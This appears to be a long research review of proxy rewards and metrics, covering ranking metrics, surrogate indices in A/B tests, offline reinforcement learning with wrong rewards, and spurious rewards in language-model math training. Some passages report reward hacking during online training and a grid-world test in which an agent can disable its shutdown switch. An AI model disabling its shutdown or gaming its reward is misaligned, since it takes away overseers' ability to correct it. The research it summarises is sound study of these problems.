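Researchers have disagreed for years about how general the effect is. *The whens and hows of learning to rank for web search* (Macdonald, Santos and Ounis, 2012) describes both sides. Donmez and colleagues reported that training on the evaluation metric gives the best results if there is enough training data. Yilmaz and Robertson replied in 2010 that there may not be enough. They argued that the metric limits what the learner can find out about relevance, because the learner gets that information through changes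 in the metric. A more informative metric therefore makes better use of limited data. The two findings are compatible, and together they imply that the advantage of training on a different metric should shrink as data accumulate.

In Macdonald and colleagues' experiments, training on nDCG, the more informative metric, worked better than training on expected reciprocal rank, even when the results were evaluated by expected reciprocal rank. Expected reciprocal rank is the more realistic model of how people search, since it assumes that users are less likely to read on after a good result.

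Yu (2020) argues for the opposite approach in *Optimize What You Evaluate With*. Yu trained neural networks on smoothed versions of the metrics, using a public data set of about 30,000 search queries. For the single top result, training on nDCG gave an nDCG of 0.475, or 0.483 with an improved method of calculating gradients. The best of three generic losses, which don't refer to any metric, reached 0.468. Over the top ten results, training on nDCG without the improved gradients and training on the best generic loss both gave about 0.471.

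In some of Yu's results, another metric worked better. The table gives nDCG over the top ten results for three training metrics, with plain gradients and with two modifications that Yu designed to make training easier.

| Trained on | Plain gradients | Modification 1 | Modification 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.454 | 0.476 | 0.480 |
| Average precision | 0.450 | 0.476 | 0.481 |
| nDCG | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.474 |

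Training on nDCG is clearly best with plain gradients, but with either modification, training on precision or average precision gives a higher nDCG than training on nDCG does. Yu calls this counterintuitive and suggests that the modifications helped the other two metrics more. The bottleneck account doesn't explain it well, because nDCG uses all five grades of relevance in these data, while precision and average precision only distinguish relevant from irrelevant. How well a metric works for training therefore depends partly on how easy it is to optimize.

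Another option is to leave evaluation metrics out of training. *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (Gomez, Wang and Fu, 2026) describes a method that minimizes the squared difference between each item's predicted position and the position implied by its relevance label. On search data from Bing, the method reached an nDCG of 0.500 over the top ten results, compared with 0.490 for the best version of LambdaMART, a strong and widely used relative of LambdaRank. On data from Yahoo, the scores were almost equal, at 0.793 and 0.792.

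This is weak evidence for their method, since ordinary regression, which predicts each item's relevance grade without considering order, also scored 0.491 on the Bing data and 0.793 on the Yahoo data. But it suggests that directly optimizing a ranking metric has little advantage on these data. Gomez and colleagues ran every method for 1,000 rounds, although LambdaMART stopped improving after about 100, so better tuning might have changed the small differences.

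These studies treat a ranking metric such as nDCG as the true objective, but users don't care about nDCG. *RewardRank* (Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict how useful a whole list would be to a user, then trained a ranking system to maximize that prediction. When simulated users judged the lists, optimizing nDCG was not the best choice. One simulation was based on a model of clicks and the other on a language model, so the result depends on how well they imitate people.

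*Metric-agnostic Ranking Optimization* (Ai, Wang and Bendersky, 2023) gives practical reasons to use simulated users. Real satisfaction and engagement vary greatly between people who see the same list. Platforms often record them only for the whole page, which doesn't show which item helped, and collecting them means experimenting on real users. The paper proposes training a surrogate model to predict these measures and then optimizing the model's predictions.

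### Predicting an outcome that arrives late

Progress on many platforms' main goals, such as keeping subscribers, takes months to observe. To test a change, a platform runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A typical test lasts three days to three months, and large platforms run more than 10,000 tests a year, so they can't wait for the long-term result of each one.

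One solution is the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, define as the predicted value of the long-term outcome given several short-term ones. A researcher first uses older data, which include the long-term outcome *Y*, to estimate

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

where *S* stands for the short-term measures and *X* for what was known about each person beforehand. The researcher then calculates μ for everyone in the new experiment and compares the averages of the treatment and control groups.

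This works under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out formally:

- Nothing except the treatment makes the experimental groups differ systematically, once *X* is taken into account.
- Among people with the same *S* and *X*, knowing who received the treatment tells us nothing more about *Y*. Prentice proposed this condition, called surrogacy, in 1989.
- The relationship between *S*, *X* and *Y* is the same in the older data as in the experiment.

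Surrogacy requires that the treatment affect the real outcome only through the short-term measures. If this holds, the index can give a more precise estimate of the treatment's effect than the real outcome does, even when the real outcome is available, because the index leaves out variation unrelated to the treatment.

Suppose that half of a streaming service's new subscribers watch something in their first week. A year later, 80% of these active users still subscribe, compared with 40% of the inactive ones. A new feature raises the active share from 50% to 52%, so the index predicts that retention will rise from 60% to 60.8%. A test that counts subscribers after a year needs about 59,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test that uses the index needs about 9,800 and takes a week. The year-long test needs more users because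 factors other than first-week activity account for five-sixths of the variance in retention.

Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training program in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data. Matching that precision with the long-term data would have required about 2.4 times as many participants.

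Some short-term measures work less well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate effects on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue customers eventually brought in. Choosing whom to target by maximizing raw revenue over one to six months, however, was not detectably better than existing practice. Decisions based on the index were similar to decisions based on the true outcome, but Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had too little statistical power to rule out a real difference.

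### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates well with the outcome and still make the outcome worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. Suppose the streaming service sends every new subscriber daily notifications. More people watch something in the first week, but the notifications also annoy them.

| | Active in week one | Active users who stay a year | Inactive users who stay a year | Retention predicted by the index | Actual retention |
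| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notifications | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Daily notifications | 60% | 70% | 30% | 64% | 54% |

The index predicts a gain of 4 points, but retention falls by 6. Surrogacy fails because active users who got notifications are less likely to stay than active users who didn't. The annoyance of the notifications lowers retention without affecting activity in the first week.

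Measuring annoyance as well might fix this, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the paradox can occur even if the whole effect on the outcome passes through the short-term measures. The cause is then confounding, where a hidden factor influences both those measures and the outcome.

For example, suppose that half of the subscribers have plenty of free time and the other half are busy. Of those with free time, 80% are active in the first week, and 85% of the active ones stay, compared with 90% of the inactive ones. Only 20% of the busy subscribers are active, and 35% of the active ones stay, compared with 40% of the inactive ones. Being active makes anyone 5 points less likely to stay, perhaps because they run out of things to watch. But overall, 75% of active users stay and only 50% of inactive ones,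 because most active users have free time. If a change makes another 10% of each group active, the index predicts that retention will rise by 2.5 points, but retention actually falls by 0.5 points.

Real platforms have seen such reversals. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bing made its search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries, which a platform could mistake for engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active.

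Most of the workshop's participants nevertheless thought reversals were rare. At Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data in 95% of 200 tests. Reversals were more common for changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games, and some pricing experiments. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the same measure.

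This is informed opinion more than systematic evidence, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge. Two months is short, given that the effects on Facebook took much longer to reverse. Platforms also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, especially when they are bad, so they have less evidence about how well surrogates predict harm. The long-term outcomes are business outcomes, which may differ from what is good for users.

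Optimizing the surrogate can also cause the paradox. One participant described a platform that finds in past experiments that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. If the platform then sends a notification every seven days, it raises day-7 engagement in a way that none of the earlier changes did, so day-7 engagement no longer predicts day-60 engagement well.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

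A platform that has run many tests can check which metric would have led to the best decisions. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) work out how much a metric is worth if a company launches every change that appears to improve it. When true effects are normally distributed around zero, the expected gain in the true objective is proportional to

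ρ · √(*v*/(*v* + *e*)),

where ρ is the correlation between a change's true effects on the metric and on the true objective, *v* is the variance of its true effects on the metric across changes, and *e* is the variance of the measurement error. For the true objective, ρ = 1, but *e* may be much larger than *v*. A noisy measurement of the true objective is therefore also a kind of proxy, and a steadier metric with a lower ρ can beat it.

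*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) simulates a case where ρ = 0.8 and the proxy is much less noisy than the true objective. For these settings, the formula gives the following results, as a share of what a company would gain if it knew every true effect.

| Users per group | Deciding by the proxy | Deciding by the true objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 78% | 49% |
| 5,500 | 80% | 80% |
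| 20,000 | 80% | 93% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 100% |

The proxy works better in small tests, and the true objective works better in large ones. If the company launches only statistically significant improvements, the proxy's lead is larger and lasts longer, because results on a noisy measure rarely reach significance. With 1,000 users per group, the shares become 73% for the proxy and 17% for the true objective, which doesn't catch up until there are about 23,000 users per group.

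Chou then analyzed 15 Netflix tests covering 50 new versions. The analysis treated plays as the true objective and clicks as the proxy. Clicks come before plays but are less closely tied to long-term engagement. About 60% of the versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with about 25% for plays. Deciding by clicks alone had a higher expected return, measured in plays, than deciding by plays at every test size in the data, up to 25 million users per group. The returns are estimates from a statistical model fitted to past tests, and Chou withheld their size for confidentiality.

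For Netflix, a weighted average of clicks (the proxy) and plays (the true objective) did better than either alone. The best weight on clicks fell as the test got larger. It was 100% below about 2 million users per group, 52% at the typical size of 5 million, and only about 10% at 25 million.

Finding a good proxy is hard because chance can make a bad one look good. Heavy users click more and stay longer. If the group given the new version happens to contain more of them, it will show both more clicks and higher retention, even if the new version did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that the same pattern appears in fake experiments, in which researchers only reshuffle who counts as treated. A metric that rewards clickbait could therefore look like an excellent predictor of retention.

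Chou and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing each test's winning version using some of the users and measuring its effect on the others, so that a lucky win doesn't inflate the estimated effect. They used this method on 123 past Netflix tests to compare the company's existing proxy with a new one, which combined several metrics using weights learned from earlier tests. The best rule launched the version with the largest gain on the new proxy if its gain on either proxy was statistically significant. They estimated that this rule would have produced 33% more improvement in the company's main long-term metric.

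Netflix adopted the new proxy and had computed it for 257 tests by February 2025. The evidence for the 33% is suggestive, with *p*-values between 0.07 and 0.09. The comparison was between two proxies, so it doesn't show how either would have done against decisions based on the long-term metric.

More data can also make a proxy less trustworthy. In Chou's simulations, a company that relied on the proxy alone launched more useless changes as its tests grew. A change with no effect on the true objective usually still has some effect on an imperfectly correlated proxy, and a larger test is more likely to detect that effect. With ρ = 0.8, about 28% of useless changes pass a test with 1,000 users per group, and about 45% pass one with 20,000. A test on the true objective would let through 5% at either size.

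## When the training data keeps a wrong reward from doing harm

In one branch of reinforcement learning, the past data an agent trains on can matter so much that the reward hardly affects what it learns. Agents have learned to perform a task well from rewards that were always zero, random, or the exact opposite of the true reward.

### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset. Each record contains a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The program can't try out actions during training, which makes the method attractive where trial and error is dangerous.

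The program has to estimate the value of actions that the records don't contain, and because it looks for the highest value, it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. An ordinary learner would try such an action, get less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't test it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which standard algorithms, trained only on a fixed dataset, did worse than the mediocre policy that had collected it, and the gap grew as the dataset got larger.

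The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of anything the data say little about. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

estimated value of (*s*, *a*) = reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(*s*, *a*),

where the penalty Γ is small for actions that appear often in the data and large for rare ones. Without pessimism, the data need to cover every policy the learner might consider. With it, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the learner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well. The penalty that Yu and colleagues placed on unusual answers applies the same idea to choosing among a language model's replies.

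Later penalties also lower the value of earlier actions, because each estimate includes the value of what follows. An action that is common in the data gets a low value if it leads to states the data doesn't cover. A penalty on single actions for departing from the reference policy doesn't account for where those actions lead.

### Blank, random and reversed rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the reward matters. They used datasets from D4RL, a standard offline collection, for three simulated robots: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah. Each robot should move forward as fast as possible, and an episode ends early if the hopper or walker2d falls. The researchers replaced the true reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative.

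The table gives results for ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from many stages of training, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert policies.

| Dataset | Policy behind the data | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
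| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

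In every row but the last, training on any of the three wrong rewards produced a better policy than the one that collected the data, though the gain on halfcheetah-medium was tiny. On hopper-medium, all three also produced better policies than training on the true reward did.

The column with falls removed is the fairer comparison, because the researchers also deleted the final record of each fall for the runs with wrong rewards. Otherwise, a fall would count as a known ending, and falling over would be a way to stay within the data. On the random hopper data, this deletion alone raised the true reward's score from 5.6 to 18.8. The zero reward's lead over 18.8 is within the variation between runs, while the negated reward's lead is larger.

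Li and colleagues also tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward, choosing the setting that earned the most true reward in trial runs. They then reported results from ten new runs. A designer who lacks the true reward couldn't tune the algorithm this way, so the scores show what a wrong reward can achieve when the level of pessimism is well chosen.

The hopper's true reward includes one point for each step it stays upright, and a hopper that stands still for the full 1,000 steps scores about 31 on D4RL's scale. The random policy that generated the first dataset fell after 22 steps on average. The agent trained on that data with the negated reward stayed up for 959 steps, even though its reward penalized each one. Its score of 30.5 therefore reflects standing, with hardly any forward movement. On the medium data, scores above 90 required real hopping.

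Other algorithms gave mixed results. PSPI, also provably pessimistic, behaved much like ATAC. The decision transformer scored between 62 and 64 on hopper-medium under every reward, perhaps because it doesn't explicitly maximize reward. CQL, a popular algorithm, fell from 81.4 with the true reward on walker2d-medium to 2.0 with the zero reward. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward after the falls were removed, so the drop can't be attributed to the wrong reward.

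### A key, some lava and an early cutoff

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world in which an agent has 20 steps. The agent earns 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. It loses 0.01 for each other step until it reaches the key, where it can stay without penalty. The dataset contains 100 identical episodes that go straight to the key and 400 identical ones that touch the lava. The recording stops when the agent touches lava, whereas the successful episodes run to the end.

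An agent that copied the most common action in the data ended up in the lava, for a total of −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI reached the key and earned 0.92, the best possible total, whether it was given the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

This happens because the data are cut off at the lava, and PEVI assigns a very low value to any future the data don't cover. With a zero reward, both routes earn nothing, so any penalty for an unknown future makes the key route better. With the negated reward, the key route earns −0.92 and the lava route about 1, so a penalty of a little over 2 is enough to reverse the order. Random rewards average 0.5 per step, which favors the longer route even without a penalty.

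If the lava episodes had also run for all 20 steps, the two routes would have tied under the zero reward. PEVI penalizes rare actions, so it would then have favored the lava route, which appears four times as often.

The hopper data have a similar pattern. A recording ends when the hopper falls, so longer episodes are usually better. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. The agent has to stay upright to stay within the data for a long time.

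The same effect appeared in 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, where each dataset held 10 episodes from a scripted policy and 100 from a noisy version of it. For inserting a peg, copying the data succeeded 58% of the time on new goals, compared with 82% for ATAC with the true reward and 92% for ATAC with the negated reward. The negated reward was positive at every step, so failed episodes, which ran longer, collected more reward than successful ones. But failed episodes were cut off at a time limit, so the data didn't show what would have happened next, while successful ones reached a marked ending that the algorithm treats as a safe place to stay forever. For opening a drawer, by contrast, copying succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 72% for the true reward and 35% for the zero reward.

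Li and colleagues added the marked endings themselves. In the original Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or not, and they say such data generally lack the helpful bias.

### When any reward will do

The formal account says that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a different problem from the one its designer wrote down:

maximize *J*_given(π), subject to π never taking an action in a state where the data have no record of it.

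Here *J*_given is the average total reward under the given labels. Pessimism produces the constraint because the algorithm has to do well under every reward that agrees with the labels on the data, including one that is extremely low everywhere else. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

A wrong reward then does harm only to the extent that it selects a bad policy from those that satisfy the constraint. Suppose we solve the constrained problem for each reward in a set of possible rewards, and ε is the largest amount by which any solution's true value falls short of the best policy's. The data are then "1/ε-positively biased" toward that set of rewards. The bias is stronger when the worst shortfall is smaller, and infinite when there is no shortfall.

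The condition is strict if the set includes the zero reward, because every policy that stays within the data is then a solution and must be good. Data from an optimal policy alone meet the condition, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Data from poor policies can also meet it if each episode ends before or when it goes wrong. For rewards that differ from the true one only by potential-based shaping, any data meet the condition, since those rewards already rank all policies correctly.

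The missing records rule out the bad plans, as the cleaning robot's small battery does, although here the agent could physically carry out those plans.

Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning is "doubly robust", meaning that it finds a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. Both cases assume that the data contain what the best policy would do, and the theory doesn't account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

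The same argument suggests that deleting the unsafe records is a simple way to train for safety. The researchers tried this on 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets, this time with the true reward. ATAC kept within the safety limit on 9 of them, compared with 7 for the best specialized algorithm on each dataset. On the four circling tasks, however, it reached about three to six times the limit. The researchers call these results preliminary.

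### The price of broader data

Data that protect against a wrong reward also limit how much a correct one can help. Adding expert episodes to the medium halfcheetah data raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 51 to 92. With the zero reward, the score rose only from 43 to 46, and with the negated reward it stayed at 41. All halfcheetah episodes have the same length, and the mixture contains many ways to last to the end, some of them poor, so the algorithm needs an informative reward to tell the good ones from the poor ones.

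The hopper shows the same tradeoff. Switching from medium to medium-replay data raised the score from 85 to 102 when training on the true reward, but lowered it from 92 to 48 when training on the negated reward. PSPI with the negated reward scored 31.0 on the medium-replay data and stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, which means it learned to stand still. Unlike the medium data, the medium-replay data allowed it to survive without hopping.

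Biased data can also make an agent behave badly under a correct reward. Suppose the grid world's recordings stopped when the agent reached the key, without marking this as a safe ending, but continued to the full 20 steps after it touched lava. The key route would then earn 0.92 minus the penalty for an unknown future, and the lava route would earn −1.19. With any penalty above 2.11, the agent would go into the lava even when trained on the true reward. Pessimism only makes the agent stay within the data, and whether that is good depends on who decided what to record. Li and colleagues warn that an offline learner may pick up social biases from its data, and that relabeling the data with a different reward can't easily remove them.

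Shin, Dragan and Brown had independently noticed in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) that the reward often made little difference. They replaced the true reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward, and by their measure performance dropped by less than 20% on 12 of 17 tasks. The larger drops came where the data served many purposes. In one maze, the data showed a ball traveling to randomly chosen places, but the task was to reach a particular place. Training with the true reward produced a score of 134.6. Training with zero reward produced 34.5, which was lower than a random policy's 44.8.

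These scores come from AWR, an existing algorithm that copies the data when the reward is zero, which works if the data are good. But in some of the ties, both results were poor. With the true reward, AWR scored only 468 on expert halfcheetah data, against 4,096 on medium data, so matching its score on the expert data doesn't show good performance.

Both papers imply that a high score on an offline benchmark may be weak evidence of how well an algorithm uses rewards. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acted on this by checking its datasets with zero, random and negated rewards, on the grounds that a dataset is unsuitable for testing methods that learn a reward if training on these rewards works well.

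### Applications and online training

Two applied studies from 2025 give mixed evidence on whether training data can keep a wrong reward from doing harm. One of them, *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, trained a system for diabetes care on patients' preferences, with some or all of the preference labels reversed. Performance fell significantly only when all the labels were reversed. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible cause but doesn't isolate its effect.

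In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025), zero labels made training noisy for CQL and for IQL, another common algorithm, and neither showed signs of settling down. Both base each value estimate on estimates for later states, so errors can accumulate. BPPO, which mainly raises the probability of actions with above-average returns, was least affected. The paper notes that stable training doesn't guarantee a better policy, so the noise is weak evidence that the zero labels did lasting harm.

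The protection also depends on the dataset staying fixed. Developers often train a model offline and then continue training it online, where it can find new behavior. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether more conservative offline training makes the online stage safer. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B offline at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training held it to its original behavior. They then trained it online against a learned reward and tracked its accuracy on math problems. Their measure of damage from reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31 to 43 to 146.

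Three settings fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six, so this result may not hold up, though it would be an important warning if it did. The measure divides the learned reward and accuracy by their respective starting values, then adds up the gap between them wherever it is positive. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million, which suggests a starting value close to zero. The measured variety was almost the same at all three levels, which counts against the proposed explanation that conservative training narrows the range of replies.

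### Random rewards that make an agent cautious

The offline experiments replaced the true reward with a random one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead keeps the designer's reward and uses random rewards to measure side effects. Its method, attainable utility preservation, is meant for a designer whose reward may be wrong and who wants to be able to correct it before the agent breaks something that can't be replaced.

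The method generates several auxiliary rewards. For each one, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how much of auxiliary reward *i* the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent then maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

where *R* is the designer's reward, ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action is expensive if it greatly changes what the agent could achieve, whether up or down. Increases count because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost anything, including the wrong goal.

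Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal either by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or by taking a route that left the crate movable. The auxiliary rewards gave each state a random value between 0 and 1, so they contained no information about crates. But once the agent pushes the crate into the corner, it can no longer reach any state where the crate is elsewhere, and random rewards assign value to many of those states. The penalty therefore led the agent to take the harmless route. The experiments used 30 random rewards by default, but five were enough.

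If the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue others, finding a random reward that protected the crate would take an enormous number of tries. Five were enough, which suggests that these abilities are correlated, at least in such small worlds. The information about what to avoid comes from how the world works, since irreversible actions make many goals unreachable at once.

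The method depends on the strength of the penalty. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every *Q*ᵢ to zero and makes the penalty exactly λ. With the default λ of 0.67, reaching a goal worth 1 still gives a net reward of 0.33, but with λ above 1 the agent never finishes its task.

The version that learned without a model of its world also failed one of the five tests. In that test, a switch would shut the agent down unless the agent disabled it within two steps. Disabling the switch should have drawn a large penalty, since it let the agent keep running. But the penalty compared disabling it now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. With the discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch immediately and 249 if it waits, a difference of 1. A comparison with being shut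 down would have given a difference of about 250. Turner and colleagues propose using a model to look several steps ahead, so that the comparison includes the shutdown.

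## When random and incorrect rewards improve a language model

In 2025, researchers found that random rewards raised one popular language model's math score almost as much as correct grading did. The offline agents could do well on random rewards because a fixed dataset kept them away from bad behavior, but a language model in ordinary reinforcement learning has no such dataset, because it trains on replies that it writes itself. Every policy earns the same average from random rewards, which makes them trivial in Skalse and colleagues' terms, so they should have taught the model nothing.

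### The result and where it stopped

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized for mathematics. The true objective was to answer correctly, which they measured on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model initially scored 49.4%. They then ran the same 300-step training with different rewards.

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Change in accuracy (points) |
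| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Giving the known answer | +29.1 |
| Incorrect label | Giving one particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting any final answer in a box | +13.8 |

To create the incorrect labels, the researchers found the model's most common answer to each training question and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong. They then rewarded replies that gave that wrong answer. The format reward had added 22 points by step 150, but its gain shrank with further training.

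The effect mostly vanished or reversed in other model families. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from correct rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about 7 points from either correct or majority-vote rewards. Every other reward, including the random and incorrect ones, left these two models between 0.4 points better and 11.5 points worse.

The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's release, the rewards other than correct grading changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so differences of less than about 2 points may be due to chance.

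### How GRPO turns coin flips into updates

Shao and colleagues trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of policy gradient. As usual, the model writes several replies to each question, here 16, and training favors those with above-average rewards. GRPO adds three steps:

1. The algorithm divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation *s* of the group's rewards, which gives *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)/*s*. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1.
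2. Each token (a word or piece of a word) gets the advantage of its whole reply.
3. The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of replies, eight in this case. To keep the model from moving too far, it clips the updates.

Clipping uses the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the batch. For each token, the algorithm maximizes

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*),

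where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside that range with the nearest limit, and ε was 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and has already become more than 20% likelier, the algorithm stops raising it. If it has a negative advantage and has already become more than 20% less likely, the algorithm stops lowering it.

When rewards are assigned by coin flip, every reply's advantage averages zero, so without clipping the average update is also zero. Most of the replies are correct, but this doesn't explain the result, because correct replies receive most of the penalties as well as most of the rewards.

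Clipping changes this. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.02 when the model wrote the batch, and an earlier update has raised it to 0.025, above the limit of 0.024. If the coin flip rewarded the reply containing the token, clipping blocks any further increase. If it didn't, the update still lowers the token's probability. On average, the updates now push the probability back down.

If a token's probability starts at 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never pushes this one back down. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping holds back increases in the probability of unlikely tokens but not of very likely ones, and so strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

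This argument is incomplete, because clipping also pushes the rare token back up if it falls below 0.016. But the paper's measurements are consistent with it. The average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose during training with clipping and stayed about the same without it.

### The habit of writing code

Strengthening a model's existing habit only helps if that habit tends to produce correct answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 replies, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Replies with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of replies with code to 95.6%.

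Other models behaved differently. The Llama models wrote no code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its replies. Only 21% of those replies were correct, compared with 40% of its replies in ordinary language, so writing code more often would not have helped.

Shao and colleagues also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B start each reply with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. The format reward, which they gave for boxed answers, stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they restricted it to replies without Python.

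However, the increase in code can't explain the whole gain. If replies with and without code had kept their original accuracies, it would have raised overall accuracy to only about 59%, accounting for 10 of the 21.4 points gained. The incorrect-label reward helped just as much on MATH-500 when replies with Python received no reward. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved accuracy, since the untrained model often repeated itself.

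Incorrect labels may also help because they aren't random. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so reaching them took mostly sound reasoning. A reply also had to contain a readable final answer to match the label.

The test of clipping gave mixed results. The researchers removed its effect in three ways. One switched clipping off, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. Random rewards then brought no meaningful improvement on average, but some runs without clipping still reached high accuracy. The runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to improve.

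### Memorized test questions

Another possibility is that the model had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the questions on a newer test that neither could have seen.

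The test results also fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 AIME questions and none of the 2025 ones, and random rewards helped it much more on the 2024 questions.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, and trained the model on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined the model's arithmetic, unlike Shao and colleagues' reward for one particular wrong answer.

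They conclude that random rewards produced gains because of contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data. But their new problems are long calculations, while MATH-500 consists of competition problems, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long calculations. The failure of random rewards on the new problems therefore doesn't show that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500.

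Memorization can also be looser than storing answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, but stopped writing code when they reworded the story around them. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the model had trained on the same questions with different numbers. If so, it learned a method tied to those questions, which goes beyond recalling answers but isn't a general skill.

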